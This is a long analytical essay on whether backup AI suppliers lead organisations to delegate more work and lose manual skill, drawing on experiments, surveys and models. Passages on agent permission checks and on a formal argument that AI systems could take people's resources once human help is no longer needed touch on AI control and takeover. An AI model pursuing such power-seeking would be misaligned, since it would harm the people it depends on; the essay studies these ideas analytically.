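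Recruiters followed the near-perfect tool's advice in about 85% of cases, the good tool's in 74% and the weaker tool's in 53%. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the good tool about 19, and those with the weaker tool about 30. The one-second difference is too small to count, so the good tool did not make recruiters work less. The weaker tool made them work more, perhaps because they had a second opinion to consider and reason to doubt it.

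The effect on accuracy was smaller than the paper's title suggests. On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, recruiters without AI averaged 7.1. The weaker tool raised this by about 0.3 and the good tool by about 0.1. The difference between the tools is borderline statistically significant, and it disappears when the score counts only whether the decisions were right. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick that overstates the result, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's figures they did slightly better, though not by enough to rule out chance.

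The experiment varied how often these recruiters' AI was wrong, whereas adding a second supplier reduces how often an AI is unavailable. Fewer outages give a hospital clerk no new reason to trust the content of the discharge letters. The parallel would be closer if the hospital used its second supplier to review the first one's letters, because more of them would then be right and the clerk would have less reason to read them. The experiment also fixed the number of applications, so a recruiter could delegate more of the judgement in each one but couldn't delegate more applications. For the hospital, growth in the amount of delegated work matters most.

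### When automation does more of the task

Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms is relevant to a later step in the levee argument. In these studies, researchers decide how much the machine does and then observe how people cope when it fails.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments of this sort. It ranked machines by how much of a task they did, from only gathering information, to also analysing it, to choosing an action or carrying it out. For each experiment, the analysts calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 while the machines worked and −0.34 when they broke down and people had to take over.

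The harm seemed to be concentrated where machines went from only analysing information to also choosing what to do. In experiments that compared the two kinds of machine, the correlation during breakdowns was −0.90. People who still have to make the decision probably stay more aware of the situation than people who watch a machine make it. For the hospital, this suggests that clerks would be better prepared for an outage if the AI only summarised referrals than if it also decided where to send them.

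The results on automation failures come from only nine of the 18 experiments, most of which used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple systems in kind rather than in degree. Even taken at face value, the meta-analysis shows only that more delegation makes failures harder to handle. Researchers set the amount of automation in the experiments, so the meta-analysis can't show whether a backup would have led anyone to choose more.

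### Programmers and their coding agents

Programmers choose how much to delegate to Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic studied them in early 2026, the program asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it carry out a whole session without asking.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did it in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* notes that this growth was smooth across releases of new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. These stretches were extreme cases, and a typical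 one lasted about 45 seconds throughout the period.

These figures are not clear evidence of a levee effect, in which people see few disasters and drop their guard, because experience with an agent is not a protection. Someone who has used the agent 750 times has learned which tasks it does well, and may be right to trust it more. People who didn't trust it may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from users who always wanted to give the agent more independence but took a while to change the settings.

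Experienced users kept paying attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They had apparently moved from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may well be a sensible way to supervise, but it requires them to still understand the work.

In Trammell's model, added safety encourages more use only if people were holding back because of the danger. The study helps with part of this question. Anthropic concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle, so delegation has room to grow. But the usage figures can't be used to separate fear of failure from habit, company rules or a liking for doing the work oneself, and a backup would affect only the fear of failure.

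A change to the same program later in 2026 comes closer to the direct test because it added a protection on a known date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would review each action and block those that looked dangerous, so users no longer had to approve each one. The company reported that this let the agent work unattended for longer. Users at business customers that had adopted the new mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

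Agents did more work under the new protection, as the levee argument predicts. But the customers who adopted the mode early chose to do so and may have been the ones with the most work to hand over. Removing the approval step also saves time, so an agent that doesn't stop every few minutes to wait for a click will finish more work in a day even if the user feels no safer. Anthropic attributes the extra output to fewer interruptions, though it has an interest in reporting that its product makes people productive.

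Many users were also already delegating freely, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. For them, the automatic check added safety to a level of delegation they had already chosen, as the sceptic would expect.

Anthropic's staggered rollout of the change could provide better evidence than the 25% figure. In mid-August, new sessions for individual subscribers and small teams switched to the automatic check unless users had set a different default. Large enterprise customers kept manual approval for the time being unless they opted in. Anyone with the records could compare how much delegation grew in the two groups over those weeks, as Longenecker compared homes behind levees with homes elsewhere. Enterprises differ from individual subscribers in many ways, but at least Anthropic, rather than the customers, set the timing. The comparison still wouldn't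 measure manual capacity, because a count of pull requests can't be used to tell whether the programmer could have written the code.

### Chubby, the service that hardly ever failed

Google had an internal problem of this kind years before anyone delegated office work to AI. Its engineers run a lock service called Chubby. When thousands of computers work on the same data, only one should be in charge of a given task, or two of them may make conflicting changes. Chubby grants a "lock" to one computer at a time and keeps small but essential records that the others can read.

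Chubby runs as several copies on different machines, and its global version spreads them across regions of the world. If one copy fails, the others keep running. Engineers on other teams therefore benefited from the backup without having to do anything, much like ward staff who don't know that the hospital has a second AI supplier.

Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, told the story in the company's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. The global version failed so rarely that other teams assumed it would never go down and began to write software that could not work without it. When it occasionally did go down, their services failed too, often in ways that Google's users could see.

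*Why Google Crashes their own Service* explains that the engineers who ran Chubby couldn't rewrite other teams' software, but they could decide how reliable Chubby would be. They had set a target for the share of time it should be available, and they began taking it down on purpose whenever it had exceeded that target by too much over a period.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the target was 99.995% availability, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. If Chubby was on course for 99.9999%, or about half a minute of downtime, the engineers could use some of the nearly 26 minutes to spare for a planned outage. A team whose software failed whenever Chubby was down would find out soon after writing it, during an outage that the engineers could end at any time.

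This case fits the levee argument more closely than any of the other evidence. The protection worked, small failures became rare, people stopped preparing for them, and the failures that remained did more damage. The engineers could see the teams' carelessness in software that had no provision for an outage, so they didn't have to infer it from statistics. Their remedy also acted on the right cause. They thought people had been careless because failures were rare, so they made failures more frequent while keeping the service as fast and useful as before.

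It is still an engineer's account of one service at one company, and it includes no count of careless dependencies before and after the planned outages began. Some teams might have failed to prepare even if the service had been much less reliable, because preparation takes time and doesn't improve a product on an ordinary day. Software also differs from people in that a fallback for outages, once written, doesn't fade with disuse as a person's skills can, although it may stop being compatible with the software around it.

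Chubby's history is also better evidence that reliable services lead people to neglect their fallbacks than that reliability leads them to delegate more work. A team could respond to a planned outage by adding a fallback and still use Chubby as heavily as before. In the terms used for the hospital, the equivalent of its manual capacity would rise while its delegation stayed the same. Still, if teams had expected Chubby to fail, they might have kept some of their critical functions off it.

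### What customers do after an interruption

If reliability encourages dependence, interruptions should discourage it. After an outage, a firm can add a supplier, delegate less, train its staff to work without AI, or carry on as before. Its choice would help show whether people learn from small failures, as the levee argument assumes.

Analysts responded to the outages of 3 September 2026 by recommending that customers use several models and make continuity plans. Their advice isn't evidence of what customers did. Counting new contracts with second suppliers wouldn't be enough either, since a firm could sign one and change nothing else. Someone would have to check the same firms a year later to see whether those with a backup had delegated more than similar firms without one.

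An outage can make that comparison fairer than usual, because a routing error at OpenAI affects customers whether or not they were planning to expand their use of AI. Researchers could compare firms whose supplier failed with similar firms whose supplier did not, and see whether the affected firms delegated less in the following months. If they didn't, the hospital may never have learned much from the monthly outages that a second supplier prevents.

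An AI outage of a few hours may be too short to change anyone's habits, because most customers can wait. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, lasted about 18 days in 2026, long enough that many users would have needed another way to get their work done. A firm that switched to another company's model practised using a backup AI, and its staff may have learned only that switching is easy. If a firm gave the work back to people, its managers would have found out how much they had handed over to AI and who could still do it.

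If the levee argument is right, the firms that already had a second supplier should have been disrupted least by the suspension, and so should have cut their delegation least afterwards or continued to increase it. If firms with and without a second supplier changed their delegation by about the same amount, then price, quality or habit probably drove the change, rather than the second supplier.

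## The case that the comparison with levees fails

Sceptics think companies hand work to AI because it is useful and cheap and because their competitors do the same, so a backup should have little effect on how much they use it. They also regard most of any extra use as a benefit. On this view, a backup for AI protects people without causing the changes that make a levee dangerous.

### Why firms use AI

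The firm in the earlier example, whose daily output is worth 100, delegated 70% of its work instead of 20% after adding a second supplier. If delegating this further 50% saves 5% of that work's value, the firm gains 2.5 a day, or 625 over 250 working days. With only one supplier and ten outage days a year, delegating the same work would have cost an extra 100 a year in outages, provided that staff could still do 80% of it by hand. Delegating it was therefore worthwhile even before the firm had a backup, so if the firm held back, outages were probably not the reason.

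If the firm would have delegated more and lost manual capacity even without the second supplier, its outage losses with a single supplier would have been 560 a year. In that case the second supplier saved it 504 a year, the offset was zero, and the rise in actual losses from 40 to 56 a year was not a backfire.

AI adoption has grown quickly despite outages. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey results charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% between December and early May, so most of the increase came later, in months that included the joint outage of 3 September. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super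 Intelligence"* that an average of 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI over the six surveys to 4 October. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function.

Consumers don't seem to have been put off either. OpenAI said that ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In December it still reported more than 1.2 billion, along with over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are the company's own numbers, and someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

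Small-business owners mostly mention speed when they describe what AI does for them. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 72% of those using AI said they get work done faster. In a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants in its small-business programme, 74% of AI users named efficiency and time savings as a major benefit, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But what users like about AI is weak evidence of what stops other firms from using it, or the same firms from using it more. Stated reasons may also be a poor guide to later outcomes. TechInformed reported that economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found early adopters' reasons did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

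Adoption figures also don't measure how much work firms delegate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That share is much higher than in the Census survey, perhaps because the two surveys reached different kinds of firms. Yet the executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of these firms probably had little to lose in an outage. They also still had a lot of work they could delegate, and having a backup might affect how much of it they delegate next.

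### Where an interruption is dangerous

The best reply to the sceptics is that outages may matter little to someone drafting an advertisement but a great deal to a hospital, a bank or a power grid. The firm's calculation includes only the value of the work left undone, but the loss in a control room could be far greater.

Suppose that undone work costs 20 times its normal value and the staff keep their manual capacity of 80%. Delegating the further 50% would then add 2,000 a year to the firm's outage losses with one supplier and 200 with two. The saving is still 625, so the managers would refuse with one supplier and agree with two. The second supplier changes their decision whenever undone work costs between about 6 and 62 times its normal value. Below that range, they delegate even with one supplier. Above it, they refuse even with two, because the loss from one joint outage a year exceeds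 the saving.

Some evidence suggests that safety concerns limit the use of AI in such fields. It comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Its authors, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They had compiled a list of about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave and make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet.

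Their example is a sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a maker of medical-records software. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis.

That was a failure of accuracy, and a second supplier kept in reserve for outages would not have prevented it. Health care businesses are not avoiding AI in general. Kent Applied puts their use at 27.6% in early October 2026, slightly above the average for all businesses. That figure does not distinguish between a clinic that drafts letters with AI and one that lets AI decide which patients to see first. To test the reply, researchers would have to ask hospitals, banks and grid operators which tasks they keep away from AI, and whether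 they do so because it might stop working or because it might be wrong.

### What the extra use is worth

Even if a backup does cause more delegation, critics can say that this is largely what the backup is for. A family that moves to a protected flood plain gets a house by the river, and a firm that delegates more gets its work done at lower cost. Adding that gain to the earlier calculation changes the result completely:

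| Per year | One supplier, 20% delegated | Two suppliers, same behaviour | Two suppliers, 70% delegated, less manual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from further delegation | 0 | 0 | 625 |
| Outage losses | 40 | 4 | 56 |
| Balance | −40 | −4 | +569 |

Outages cost the firm 16 a year more than they did with one supplier, but the further delegation saves it 625. Compared with a firm that added the backup and changed nothing else, it loses 52 more to outages, which is still less than a tenth of the saving. The outages would outweigh the saving only if delegation saved less than about 0.4% of the work's value.

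The 5% saving is an assumption, but the conclusion also holds under a more cautious one. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. A 1.4% increase would be worth 350 a year to this firm.

The reply is that the firm receives the saving while other people bear part of the loss. A patient whose referral goes missing in an outage does not benefit from the hospital's lower clerical costs. In the firm's case, the further delegation would do net harm only if the year's one joint outage caused outsiders an additional 573 of harm, almost six days of the firm's output. Harm on that scale is hard to imagine for a marketing agency but easy to imagine for a hospital, where one delayed diagnosis can do more harm than a week of paperwork is worth. But outsiders can also gain, because customers will receive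 much of the 625 if competition forces the firm to cut its prices.

Skills raise a similar problem. A firm that trains clerks pays the full cost, but other employers benefit if the clerks change jobs or can be borrowed in an emergency. Each firm therefore has reason to train fewer people than firms as a group would want. Training can fall even without dismissals, because a clerk whom nobody hires doesn't learn to sort referrals. In the PYMNTS survey, 26% of small businesses had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI, and skipped hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs. These businesses were responding to AI itself, however, so the survey is not evidence that a backup would have led them to cut more.

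Failures do more harm to others when they hit several firms at once. A firm that picks the same two suppliers as its competitors raises the chance that they will all stop at once, but it has no reason to budget for the trouble this causes its customers. The benefit argument therefore works well for a single firm whose customers can go elsewhere, but less well for a whole industry that relies on the same few suppliers.

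### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

A hospital with two AI suppliers can leave either one, or threaten to, but a town has no other levee to switch to. In that respect a backup makes the hospital less dependent, whereas the levee comparison seems to predict the opposite.

Large companies increasingly have this option. The share running at least three families of AI models rose from 68% to 81%, according to a chart published with Messer (2026), *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*. Using several models for different tasks isn't the same as keeping one in reserve, but a company that has already connected several can switch more easily. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), argue that leading models are largely interchangeable and cheap to switch between, and that competition will probably push their price down towards the cost of running them. (Akash Kapur is not related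 to Sayash Kapoor.)

Having many suppliers can also make a whole society less fragile. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If hospitals divided their work among ten suppliers instead of two, a fault at one supplier would stop fewer hospitals at once.

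The freedom to switch may not last. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to seek profits from products built on top of the models, and to deliberately make those products hard to leave. This could happen with agents like OpenAI's "dots", which run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar and, with permission, sign in to websites on the user's behalf. Mediasat reports that OpenAI switches them on by default for its large business customers. A hospital that gave such an agent access to its correspondence and accounts could not replace it just by sending requests to another company's model.

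But even if switching stays easy, a second supplier doesn't make it easier to give up AI. The firm with 70% of its work delegated saves 875 a year by using AI, at 5% of the work's value. If one supplier raises its annual charge by 1,500, the firm moves to the other. If a chip shortage raises both charges by 1,500, AI costs the firm 625 a year more than doing the work by hand. The firm could take the work back, but if hiring and training people cost 3,000, it would need almost five years to recover the expense, so it might well keep paying for AI. A court ruling that banned AI from sorting referrals would likewise affect both of a hospital's suppliers on the same day.

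In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, and respondents could say a limit would hurt without showing by how much. Still, their answers concern access to AI as a whole, so switching suppliers would not prevent the harm they expect.

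### Harm now and harm later

Even if backups make people careless, doing without them, as the puzzle about the climber and the chalk might suggest, would do harm immediately. The hospital with a single supplier loses 480 hours of work a year, and its patients wait longer for letters and referrals.

Suppose the levee argument is right about this hospital, and a second supplier would lead it to double its delegation to 160 hours a day and lose all its manual capacity. It would then lose 160 hours of work on each day that both suppliers were down. Its yearly loss would reach the current level only if that happened on three of the year's twelve outage days. One very long outage of both suppliers could also cancel the benefit of the backup. But if it came in addition to the ordinary outages, and those never coincided, it would have to last about forty days in every ten years, even if a hospital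 without the backup could keep doing half of the work by hand throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI policy supports the case against refusing backups. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They want policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call their overall strategy resilience, and adopt a definition of it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It means acting before something goes wrong to limit the damage.

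They recommend some "no regret" policies, which should help whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems, duties to report accidents, and defences against known risks. Their measures for keeping AI systems under control include spare copies of critical components, switches that stop a system when it passes a safety limit, and designs that return it to a safe state when it malfunctions. AI fallbacks and human fallbacks would both fit easily among these measures.

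They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce, would leave society relying on a few companies, and would draw attention away from defences that still work after a model leaks.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, with the history of computer security as their main example. When worms began to spread across the internet, people paid researchers to report weaknesses, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They end by warning that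 if a country relies on nonproliferation and neglects resilience, "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks."

That is very close to the levee effect. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to limits on access to AI, but it applies equally to a hospital that trusts its second supplier and stops preparing for both to fail. By their definition, resilience includes coping with harm after it happens, so a backup that reduces manual capacity adds to resilience in one way and weakens it in another. Whether the backup counts as a "no regret" measure depends on how strong the levee effect is.

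They also predicted in the 2025 essay that companies would be tempted to let AI complete ever larger tasks on its own, but that the risks would "act as a natural check against ceding too much control". If the levee argument is right, a backup weakens this check, because managers who rarely see a failure have less reason to limit what they delegate. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their AI systems.

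In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that now is the best time to build skills, especially those that complement what AI can do. In an outage, though, the hospital would need clerks with the skills that AI had replaced.

The best reply to the argument about present harm is that people can have both a backup and preparation. Congress could have attached limits on settlement to its flood works, and a hospital can pay for a second supplier and still keep its clerks in practice.

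### Which arguments defeat the comparison

The argument that usefulness drives AI use can completely refute the comparison only for work that firms would delegate despite the outages, which probably includes most drafting, marketing and routine office work. For more dangerous work, the argument only shrinks the expected offset, because some of the extra delegation would have happened anyway. If the second supplier caused a fifth of the firm's extra delegation and none of its loss of manual capacity, the offset would be about 2%, compared with 144% if the supplier caused both changes entirely.

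The gains from delegation do not change the offset, because an outage stops just as much work however profitable that work is on other days. But they do mean that a firm whose outages cost more is not necessarily worse off. The freedom to change suppliers refutes only the claim that backups deepen every kind of dependence. The harm of going without protection is a reason to install backups even if the levee argument is right about how people respond to them.

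## Whether dependence does harm when nothing fails

The calculations for the hospital and the firm include only the work that stops during an outage. If the hospital's two AI suppliers never failed together, its expected yearly loss would be zero, however much work it delegated and however few people it trained. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose a great deal to AI that works perfectly, because institutions may stop needing them.

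### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments give people much of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that both depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so an institution that treats people too badly harms itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

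In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because it is worth their while, and most customers can pay for it because they have jobs. If AI does people's jobs more cheaply, most of the money now paid in wages will go elsewhere, and companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

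Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its population. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would escape both constraints. The closest existing examples are rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and can be less attentive to their citizens.

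Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another would remove that limit on harmful ideas.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living, but they depend for money on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This gives the government more power over them.

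In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even become richer but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because AI systems can outbid them. Neither outcome requires an AI to rebel. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

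### Money, votes and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that people who lose their wages may still own shares, land and companies. It estimates that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The objection applies best to people who already own a lot. Others would depend on the government's willingness to continue redistribution.

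Property is also only as secure as the laws that protect it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal argument about AI systems that can bargain with people and want the same resources. In this argument, peace lasts only while the AI systems would lose more from a conflict and the end of human help than they would gain by taking the resources that people require. Suppose people require 5% of all resources, and AI systems would lose 3% without human help and another 4% in a conflict. They would then lose 7% to gain 5%. Once they no longer needed human help, they would lose only 4% for the same gain. According to the paper, laws could still protect people if they remained binding after people had lost their leverage, but whether the laws would remain binding is the point in dispute.

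People would also still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents would act, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. The example of rentier states does not settle whether the vote would still protect people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so political institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, and a government that relied on AI might not.

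Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks this is unlikely, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise, strike or vote against it long before it could do so.

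Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder as AI spreads. Jedlička's criticism is still a good reason to doubt that the outcome is close to inevitable. But it doesn't show that opponents would win, and his list of social forces includes some, such as lock-in, that could help AI spread.

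Other critics doubt that the outcome would be bad. According to the forum post, well-designed AI could make better decisions than selfish and closed-minded people, and society might be able to deal with problems as they appear. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett pointed out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and that few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who could use it for human purposes. And society can deal with problems as they appear only if people still have enough influence to do so.

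Nobody has yet measured a loss of this kind. Labour's share of income was stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025, which suggests that the main economic change they fear had not happened on a large scale. A sustained fall in that share would be evidence for their account, though it could also have other causes.

### A backup that never fails

Suppose that before the hospital bought any AI, its clerks did all 80 hours of its daily referral work. If they had refused to work, the hospital would have lost those 80 hours each day, or 20,000 hours over 250 working days, so their managers had a strong reason to listen to them.

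With one AI supplier, the hospital needs the clerks for this work only on the twelve outage days a year, when they can do 40 hours of it per day. If they refused, the hospital would now lose 480 hours of work a year. With a second supplier it would lose only 40 hours, and with a perfect backup it would lose none. A perfect backup therefore removes the clerks' bargaining power along with the hospital's losses from outages.

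In this example, the AI removes almost all of the clerks' power, and the backup removes only the little that was left. The backup would matter more if the hospital had refused to delegate referrals without it, because it would then have contributed to the first, larger loss too. Either way, a backup that prevents every outage does not restore the clerks' power.

Preventing short outages could also leave the clerks less skilled, because they practise during them. This harm would occur only if the clerks lose skill when they delegate and short outages give them enough practice to keep it.

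### Two clerks and one AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of a person who does many similar tasks and can hand any of them to AI. The person's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means doing the work perfectly. The share of tasks that the person delegates, p, also runs from 0 to 1. Two equations describe how they change:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

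dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they do themselves, and learn faster when they still have many errors to correct. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with delegation, and Δ sets its strength. In the second equation, θₐ is the AI's skill and κ is how quickly people change their habits. Error is the square of the gap between skill and 1. People delegate more when the AI's error is lower than their own, and less when it is higher. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

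Huang and Vishnoi's standard settings are θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2. Two hypothetical hospital clerks, Anna and Ben, both start with a skill of 0.4. Anna delegates 10% of her referrals to the AI and Ben delegates 30%. The AI's error score is 0.25, slightly better than their 0.36, so both begin to delegate more.

Anna's skill at first rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.11 per unit of time. Ben does less by hand and forgets more, so his skill rises at only 0.24 × (0.42 − 0.24) = 0.04. Following the equations forward in small steps gives roughly these results:

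| Time | Anna's skill | Anna delegates | Ben's skill | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 11% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 6% | 0.39 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.86 | under 1% | 0.11 | over 99% |

Anna overtakes the AI just after time 1, notices that her own work is better, and stops delegating. Ben improves a little but never catches up with the AI, so he keeps delegating more until he begins to forget. For someone with a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these two outcomes is at about 24% delegation.

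Delegating helped Ben at first. His average error score, counting both his own work and the AI's, was 0.33, compared with 0.36 without AI. By time 10 his score had fallen to 0.25, but without AI his skill would have risen to about 0.89 and his error score would have fallen to about 0.01. His work was then worse than it would have been without AI, even though the AI had never failed.

A better AI makes Ben's outcome more likely. If the AI's skill were 0.7 instead of 0.5, Anna would need longer to overtake it and would become reliant too. But reliance worsens Ben's work on ordinary days only because a skilled person can do better than the AI. If the AI made no errors, delegating everything would produce the best possible work, and Ben's lost skill would matter only in an outage or if the hospital wanted to stop using AI.

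Huang and Vishnoi also tested penalties on AI output, such as those a teacher might impose on students. AI use is detected with probability q, and detected work gets an error score of 1 − θₐ instead of (1 − θₐ)². With θₐ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the AI's average error score rises from 0.25 to 0.375. That is worse than Ben's own 0.36, so he cuts back on AI at once and eventually becomes skilled, like Anna. Adding a fixed penalty of 0.125 to each delegated task would have the same effect without the need for detection. A hospital that bought AI to save time would hardly want to penalise every use of it, though it might do so for trainees.

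The model also gives a rough estimate of a backup's effect. In one variant, the AI's performance varies from task to task, and an outage can count as a task on which the AI has no skill. With twelve outage days in a year of 250 working days, the boundary for someone with a skill of 0.4 lies just under 30% delegation. If a backup cuts the outages to one day, the boundary falls to about 24%. A clerk who started at 26% would therefore become reliant with the backup instead of skilled without it. Anna would become skilled either way, and Ben, who starts just above the higher boundary, would become reliant either way.

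These figures depend on settings that Huang and Vishnoi chose for illustration, and they say the model describes a general pattern, not any real group of people. The pattern persisted when they changed several assumptions, including the assumption that people learn nothing from reading the AI's answers. Finding out whether real people lose skill this way would require measuring it.

### Colonoscopies, code and mathematics

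The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

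Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the drop, the doctors' ability to find these growths fell by about a fifth within a few months.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Counting examinations with AI, the doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, so they may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, slightly fewer than they had found without it in the earlier period. Heavier workloads or healthier patients could explain this drop just as well as lost skill could. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling in other hospitals,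 but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

An experiment at Anthropic was better designed, but it tested whether people gain a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

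Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more, while those who mostly let it write or fix their code scored below 40%. But people chose their own approach, and the more curious programmers might have scored higher anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the difference would last. For the hospital, the experiment is most relevant to new clerks, who may never learn to sort referrals if AI sorts them from their first day.

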